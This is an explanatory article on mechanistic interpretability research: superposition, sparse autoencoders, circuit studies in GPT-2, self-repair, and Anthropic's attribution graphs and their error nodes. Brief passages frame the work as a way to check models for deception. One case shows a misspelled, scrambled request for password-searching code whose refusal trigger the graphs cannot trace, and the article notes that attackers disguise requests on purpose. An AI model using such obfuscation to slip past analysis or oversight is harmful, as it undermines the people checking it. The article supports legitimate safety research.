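# How interpretability research changed when complete circuits proved out of reach

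## What reverse-engineering was meant to deliver and what it found

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work on the inside. Researchers take a network that can already do something and try to reverse-engineer the procedure it uses. They have to do this because developers design the training process but don't write the procedure, which the network learns during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

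Reverse-engineering a network usually means breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In language models, researchers found many partial mechanisms this way but no complete account of a large model. As a result, several research groups changed what they work on, starting in 2025.

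### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The values in this list at a given layer are the token's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

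Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions by weighing the tokens that come before the current one and copying information from those they attend to. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately, through a large bank of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its lists are 768 numbers long.

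The obvious way to reverse-engineer a network is to study it neuron by neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this with the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*, and found neurons that responded to curves at a particular angle and fed into later neurons that responded to circles. *Zoom In* gave the field the terms "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted mix of neurons) that stands for one thing, and a circuit is a set of features plus the connections between them. The team reported reading algorithms directly from the weights. As evidence, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

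Mixed neurons like that one are the norm in language models. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it fit in extra ones along overlapping directions, which caused a little interference. Language involves many concepts that are rarely needed, so the same effect should occur in language models.

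To interpret such a network, researchers must first find directions that don't correspond to any single neuron. The most popular tool for this became the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team announced on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. SAEs also had defects, which Google DeepMind later measured.

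When researchers find a plausible part, they intervene on it to test whether the model uses it. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its output on unrelated text, and measure how much worse the prediction gets. In activation patching, they replace it with the component's output on a chosen second prompt and check whether the answer changes accordingly. An explanation that passes such tests is called faithful.

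### The original hope

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes the safety motive as wanting to be able to say that a model will never lie to people, or never manipulate them. Ordinary testing measures average behaviour on the inputs testers thought to try, but the worry is the worst case on inputs nobody tried. With a complete list of features, researchers could check each feature instead of guessing which inputs to test.

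Elhage and colleagues had developed the idea a little further. Any model that represents the world will have to represent deception, so they did not expect to find a model without a "deception" feature. They imagined showing something subtler, that none of the features concerned with deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. That requires identifying every feature and circuit, because the check is worthless if the dangerous part is missing from the list. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, but it was the "north star" of the research, and it explains why completeness mattered so much to researchers who could have settled for interesting partial results.

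### One sentence pattern, twenty-six heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the largest early attempt to reverse-engineer a real language behaviour. It studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, a task so narrow that a person can state the algorithm for it. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

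The team worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced the signal along one path through the network with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept the heads for which this hurt the model's performance. This left 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. With every other head held at its average, this circuit kept 87% of the gap between the model's logits for the two names.

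As a piece of detective work this is impressive, and it had some predictive value. Since the mechanism depends on detecting duplicates, the team added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. (They conceded that someone could have found the trick without the circuit.)

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit was not a complete explanation. They left out the MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the ability, so they contribute something the circuit does not describe. The team also ran a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model to check whether performance fell by a similar amount in both. It did for randomly chosen heads, but a search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal left the two scores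 3.09 apart, while the intact model scored 3.56.

Later work has not settled how big this circuit is, and the answer depends a good deal on the test. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) considered only heads at the last token and swapped their outputs between prompts to find the smallest sufficient set. Three heads, all of them S-inhibition heads, met its threshold of 0.9, while the best pair scored 0.466. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked instead for compact subspaces of the activations. In six models, including LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2, it found a core that reverses the model's answer when manipulated. This is decent evidence that the models share some structure, but the core had no natural boundary either, so its size had to be set with a cutoff.

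### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once in their 2022 study, the score surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team named the eight strongest of these backup name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same behavior in whole attention layers during factual recall, where removing one layer caused another to increase its effect.

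Self-repair is a problem for ablation, the field's main test. Researchers ablate a component by disabling it, and if the model's behavior doesn't change, they infer that the component wasn't responsible for it. Under self-repair, other components compensate for the disabled one, so the behavior can continue even if that component had been producing it. Ablation then understates what the component did, and a researcher who goes on to map the remaining network is mapping a damaged network instead of the original.

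Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common self-repair is. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing downstream reacts, removing the head should lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit drops by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They ablated heads one at a time in several model families, on ordinary text, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of it came from the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a head makes the values in the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda doubted that the rest had a single explanation.

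Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think it does. On their account nothing switches on when a component disappears. Certain later units push against the component all the time, and removing it merely releases the push. To tell the two stories apart they turned the earlier signal down by degrees. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, whereas a standing counterweight should give a straight line:

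E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later unit's contribution to the answer, and "own" is the part of E that does not depend on the earlier signal. λ is the strength of that signal, which is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A later unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. In four models of seven to nine billion parameters, 68 of 81 later units had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

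The straight lines also predicted measurements that Ahmad and colleagues had held back, so the account is worth taking seriously. But the main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, with units chosen because their vocabulary was legible, and it is unclear whether the messy self-repair that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text follows the same pattern. If it does, researchers could correct for self-repair by testing at several strengths. Either way, a single deletion is poor evidence of what a part does in the intact model.

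### The sceptics' argument

By the end of 2023, some people close to the work doubted that it was heading towards its original goal. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt took the sceptical side with Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the indirect-object paper. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, defended the field.

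The sceptics began with reverse-engineering's best-known example, the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts B after the next A. They estimated that replacing such a head with a few lines of code that do exactly this would recover 10 to 20% of the performance lost when the head's output is replaced with its average. Nanda's best counterexample was a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses words the model is about to repeat, where the explanation recovered 77%, or 30 to 40% in a more specific version.

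Even a high percentage may mean little. Grammar and common words count for so much on this measure that GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance. An explanation covering 90% of GPT-4's performance could therefore consist entirely of things a weak model also does, and omit whatever makes GPT-4 worth worrying about. Greenblatt roughly estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% misses the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the target should be about 99%.

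Nanda replied that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably lies in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right, so an explanation of those places could be valuable even with a much lower overall score. Nanda added that some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because any ablation pushes a model outside its normal range. But Nanda granted that if 99% were really needed, there would be much less reason for optimism, since models were probably "a big stack of boring heuristics" interacting in odd ways.

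I would not put much weight on the exact percentages in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, which the participants themselves offered as napkin figures.

 The point about what the measure rewards holds without them.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Evidence for the boring heuristics came within a year. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, such as column addition, or from memory. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none specially tuned for arithmetic, on prompts such as "226 – 68 =", where each number is small enough to be a single token.

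The researchers located the arithmetic circuit by patching in activations from a different arithmetic problem. In Llama3-8B, a handful of attention heads move the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network write the answer there. This circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, where 1 means matching the whole model's performance. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each of those MLPs, were enough to compute the answer.

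The team then plotted how strongly each of these neurons fires for every pair of numbers. One fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others fire, for example, when the first number is even or when a number falls within some interval. The researchers could sort 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation into types like these. No single neuron subtracts 68 from 226; the model reaches 158 because many neurons with narrow rules each raise its logit slightly, and these effects add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

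Knocking out the neurons of one type cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums where that type's rule applies, and by less on other sums. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several unrelated rules supporting every answer. However, people defined the types, and a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently. Still, Anthropic later found parallel pathways for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku too.

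By the standards of 2022 this is a success, since the circuit is more faithful than the one for Mary and John and includes MLPs. However, it recovered thousands of small rules for one-step sums on numbers up to 1,000, rather than a simple algorithm. Some networks do learn simple algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer, trained on modular addition, that had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. But it seems that general-purpose models need not contain such algorithms, and arithmetic is about the easiest case to study, because everyone knows what the right procedure would look like, while nobody has a comparable reference for deception.

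### The choice

Researchers who had hoped to identify every part of a network could now accept partial explanations and try to be honest about what these leave out, or judge them by whether they help with a practical task. Nanda took this approach, and by July 2025 was describing interpretability to the podcast host Rob Wiblin as one useful tool among many. Researchers could also ask whether a given concept is present in the activations, or what a round of training altered, without first working out the whole mechanism. Or they could keep the original aim and train networks that are easier to interpret from the start. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had considered building models without superposition, which they thought was fairly achievable but expected to reduce performance a lot.

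## Anthropic's partial circuit diagrams with an error term

Anthropic's interpretability team settled for partial explanations and tried to keep track of what they left out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of how a language model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Most nodes stand for concepts, and the arrows show how one node affects another. Other nodes stand for whatever the method failed to interpret, so readers can see how much that part contributes to the answer. The team applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

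### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE shows which concepts an activation contains, but not how the model computes the next layer's concepts from them. That computation passes through an MLP layer, where the effect of each input depends on the other inputs, so there is no fixed weight between a feature before the layer and a feature after it. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, found them at least on par with SAEs, and used them to trace circuits through MLP layers.

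Models tend to repeat a concept over many layers, and if each layer has its own transcoder, the transcoders learn many near-copies of the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a single cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

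Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream and W_enc(ℓ) is the encoder, a table of learned weights that determines what each feature responds to. JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero. The transcoder then estimates the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each decoder W_dec(k→ℓ) converts the features of layer k into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

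L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ))

L_MSE is the squared distance between the estimate and the true MLP output y(ℓ). L_sparsity penalizes every active feature i. Because the tanh function levels off, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's decoder weights. The researchers choose λ and c to control how many features are active.

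The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%, so it missed roughly a fifth of what Haiku's MLP layers produce. Training a transcoder also takes a lot of compute. The team estimated that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

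### The replacement model and its correction

Once the transcoder is trained, the researchers can replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's estimates. They call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The match would probably be better on ordinary text, because the test set excluded trivial tokens by including only those that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. The mismatch comes partly from errors compounding across layers, since an error at layer 3 changes the input to the features at layer 4.

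A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. So for each prompt they study, the researchers build a local replacement model, which differs from the replacement model in two ways. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and how the normalisation steps rescale the residual stream, and hold these fixed. They also add a correction at every layer and every token:

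error = y − ŷ

The error term is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. Adding it to the estimate makes every activation and logit match the original model exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. Even a useless transcoder would match exactly, with larger errors, because the construction guarantees it. The important measure is therefore how much of the computation the errors account for.

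### Nodes, edges and errors

An attribution graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and the errors. An error node is the correction at one layer and one token. Arrows lead out of it because the correction is part of the residual stream, which later features take as input. No arrows lead into it because the researchers obtain it by subtraction and have no account of what produced it. In the original model, the MLP layer computed that part of its output from its input, like the rest, but in the graph it's a constant. In the paper's words, error nodes "pop out of nowhere", so anyone tracing an answer back towards the prompt has to stop on reaching one.

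The weight of an edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight. To get the virtual weight, the researchers take everything s writes at the layers before t, follow it through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and measure how well it matches what the encoder of t responds to. If s has activation 4 and the virtual weight is 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of t. An error node's edge works the same way, with the error vector taking the place of the feature's output.

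Because attention and normalisation are fixed and the transcoder bridges the MLP layers, these contributions add up, so a feature's total input, before its threshold, equals the sum of its incoming edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with earlier gradient-based methods for SAE circuits, which only estimated the edges. However, the graph takes the attention patterns as given. It includes the information a head moved from one token to another, but doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

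### Pruning and the two scores

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the inputs of every node to sum to 1. If M is the resulting table of weights, M² holds the strength of all two-step paths, M³ of all three-step paths, and the total influence of each node on each other node is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

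By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the nodes roughly tenfold and the edges roughly 500-fold. (Taking absolute values means that a node which suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.)

Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through interpretable parts, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of end-to-end influence that passes from the prompt to the output entirely through features.

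Suppose the answer in a small graph gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is the average of 0.80 for the answer and 0.75 for the feature, weighted by 1 and 0.8, which is about 0.78. Replacement is stricter because it excludes every path that includes an error node.

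On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. This is a single example, but switching to cross-layer transcoders also gave the biggest gain on average over 260 prompts. Adding features helped too, with diminishing returns.

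Pruning lowers the scores, because removed nodes then count as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to finish the acronym of an invented security group, the trade-off looked like this:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph that a person can read in one sitting leaves out about 30% by this measure. People usually simplify it further by grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes", because individual features are often too specific. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand and deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams, which often leave out dull but necessary parts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via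 Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping, after first cutting the number of features, typically from between 600 and 5,000 to between 200 and 700. It counts only grouped features as explained, so its completeness scores are not comparable with Anthropic's.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

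Addition allows a more thorough check, because researchers can plot what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. On "36+59=", the graph splits into parallel paths:

- One path handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5.
- Other paths handle the size of the answer at different levels of precision. Features for "about 30" and "about 59", for instance, lead to one for sums near 92.

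Neither kind of information gives the answer alone. The model combines the two near the output, and 95 is the number that fits both. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last few layers.

The lookup features provide an intermediate step that a general "sum is 5" feature needs. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, one from each number. Suppose a single feature reads the two numbers directly and fires for both 1+4 and 2+3. Its inputs for those two sums add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature also fires for a wrong sum.

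To test the graph, the team inverted groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each activation to the negative of its normal value. Inverting "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit while keeping the tens digit. But inverting "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic would give 92, and the team warns against reading too much into the exact numbers.

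This picture broadly agrees with the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues had found in neurons, and adds connections between the heuristics. It also shows how hard it is to label features. From ordinary text examples alone, the researchers had wrongly concluded that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because arithmetic has a complete table to check against, but they had no such table for the dozens of gradations of refusal features.

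Attribution graphs may partly reflect the transcoders used to build them rather than the model itself. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with co-authors from five organisations, give an example in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a review of the method. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models store numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but transcoder graphs of the same task show lookup tables. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry, so the transcoder can break a smooth curve into many separate features. The review also compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph for 57 + 39 covers only that sum, so researchers would have to study many related prompts to find a general method of addition.

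### Testing the graphs on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, which could produce the same activations as the original model through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which indicates good agreement.

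Anthropic's researchers also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model, by making the same small change in both and tracking how the effects spread. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded in later layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes of the effects could be badly wrong, and larger dictionaries did worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't.

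The successful interventions in the case studies should also be discounted somewhat. Attention was frozen during the experiments, so one feature's direct effect on the next was almost guaranteed, because it follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge between them. Only the indirect effects are a real test. The researchers also chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed. The results support claims such as "Dallas leads to Austin by way of Texas", but they are much weaker evidence that any particular edge has the right weight.

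### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they write that even in those cases the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

Sometimes most of the nodes in part of a diagram are error nodes. The researchers asked Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, with the words misspelled and the capitals scrambled. Haiku refused. Refusal features appear where the reply begins, but nearly every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so nobody can trace what in the request triggered the refusal. The transcoder had been trained on ordinary text and had few features for text like this. This is a problem for safety work because attackers disguise their requests on purpose.

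The graph can leave out the important step even when error nodes are not the problem. The team asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered B. The graph attributes this answer to the token "B" appearing in the prompt, but A and C appear there too. It doesn't show why the attention heads picked out B, because the method froze attention before the analysis began. The same step is missing for the induction heads from the field's early successes. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" and omits the matching "Aunt" that led the head there. The team calls this "a kind of regression" from older methods.

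Graphs also show only active features, while an answer may depend on features that are inactive. Haiku has features that promote "can't answer" responses, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer about an unknown person, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", and would not have found it from a single graph.

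### Shortcuts that leave no error

Because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, the transcoder can skip steps that the model takes without this showing up in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues saw a likely case in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. With the cross-layer transcoder, the Copenhagen features collapse into layer 1 and the back-and-forth disappears. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the model does work back and forth.

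A cross-layer transcoder can match the outputs of a network's layers while skipping a step in the network's computation. One example is a network small enough to build by hand, which takes four yes-or-no inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Its first layer computes the XORs and its second layer combines them, so the correct circuit has two steps. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs can reconstruct both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features act as a lookup table and write the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recover both steps.

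The sparsity loss encourages this. A new active feature in a later layer adds a full penalty of its own, whereas an already active feature that starts writing to more layers increases the penalty only through the greater length of its combined decoder. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders do activate over three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders show no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, the two types lead to different explanations of how the model recites a well-known software licence. The cross-layer graph looks like pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph shows general grammar features with a little memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true circuit for this task, so the per-layer graph could be the mistaken one.

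Error nodes measure what a transcoder fails to reconstruct. A shortcut that reconstructs everything produces no error, and it raises the replacement score because it shortens the path from prompt to answer. So the cross-layer transcoder's better scores are not by themselves evidence that its circuits are closer to the model's. Only interventions on the original model that target the intermediate step can show that.

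### Replications outside Anthropic

Other groups reproduced the method within months. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests it on a task where researchers already had a partial circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 59% of the time.

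The graph contained features that promote larger numbers, and Goodfire found them without the custom experiments used to find the original circuit. But the result was messier than that circuit. Some influential features promoted the same large numbers whatever the starting year, one affected the output only when the starting year was 11, and another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. It also fired on phrases such as "pros and cons" in ordinary text, apparently as a general feature for opposites. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner set.

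Hanna and colleagues released an open-source library that produces attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open tools had stopped at 2 billion. The website Neuronpedia lets people run the same analysis without writing code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows that suppressing the Texas step of the Dallas prompt on the site makes the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. People had generated over 7,000 graphs there by August 2025. *CLT-Forge* (2026) later added an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, the step that had remained expensive.

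Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings, with sensible graphs and some missing pieces, though the mechanisms found in small models were less interesting than those in Haiku. Cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones, even with equal parameter counts, but not dramatically. They list as a limitation that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

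### Explaining attention

Anthropic tackled the frozen attention patterns first. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover why a head attends where it does. A head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it could attend to, and the match between them gives an attention score:

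score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens, and W_QK contains the head's learned weights. If each residual stream is written as a sum of features plus an error, multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features. The researchers list the largest terms to see which pairs contributed most to the head's attention. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

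This partly explained how Haiku answers the multiple-choice question. The heads that lead Haiku to "B" respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option, and they respond more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed those features on option B and added them to option A or C, Haiku's answer shifted towards that option. But they could not determine how Haiku identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

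When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend when the stated colour fits and others when it clashes. The same heads seem to check whether 18+5=23. Surprisingly, Haiku doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one. Self-repair appeared again in the Aunt Sally example, where the team had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads to stop Haiku from repeating the name. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

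For this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because information can pass between two distant transcoder features through an enormous number of chains of attention heads. Using SAEs at every layer limits each edge to a single layer and keeps errors from accumulating. However, the edges through MLP layers, which transcoders had been adopted to make linear, are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

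Others have since tried different approaches. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the joint query-key space into a few interpretable components, and attention scores are high where queries and keys align in them. The research group OpenMOSS replaces both attention and MLP layers with interpretable parts, and Neuronpedia offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. But each added replacement can introduce its own reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues had tried two other ways of breaking up the chains of heads, including a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, and found that error nodes dominated the graphs.

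### The unexplained remainder

Researchers call the part that SAEs and transcoders fail to reconstruct "dark matter", and it has proved harder to reduce than the attention problem. Ameisen and colleagues attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept the model has learned. Human labels also lose detail that no score measures, because a label like "Texas" is much coarser than the feature's pattern of activation.

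Transcoders can be trained on the model's final predictions as well as on each layer's output, to help them keep whatever matters for the computation. The team that trained transcoders for Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review tried this on GPT-2. The replacement model's predictions moved closer to the original's, with the divergence between them falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the graph the transcoders explain, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Giving each transcoder an extra direct connection from input to output reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score for GPT-2, perhaps because the connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

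*ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of a separate dictionary, on models as large as Qwen3 32B. Because it doesn't approximate the MLP layers, it avoids the reconstruction error an approximation would introduce. But neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, neurons with their weak activations removed did clearly worse than either kind of transcoder. By 2026 Anthropic was also developing tools that turn activations into text, which don't require a circuit.

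## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

While Anthropic was building circuit diagrams from transcoder features, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was testing whether SAE features were useful for a practical task. The team had invested heavily in SAEs. In a 2024 progress update, it gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. In July, Google DeepMind followed this with *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open suite of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. According to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*, the suite comprised more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total.

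In March 2025 the team announced that it was deprioritising SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Their SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and other researchers had reported similar results on other tasks.

### No list of true features

Researchers mostly judged new SAE designs by how well they balanced accurate reconstruction against using few active features. But an SAE can do well on both measures and still learn the wrong concepts. To check, researchers would need a list of the concepts the model actually uses, and nobody has one. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs had found far more structure than chance would produce, but noted that the features that activate on an arbitrary sentence in Neuronpedia often don't have a clear explanation.

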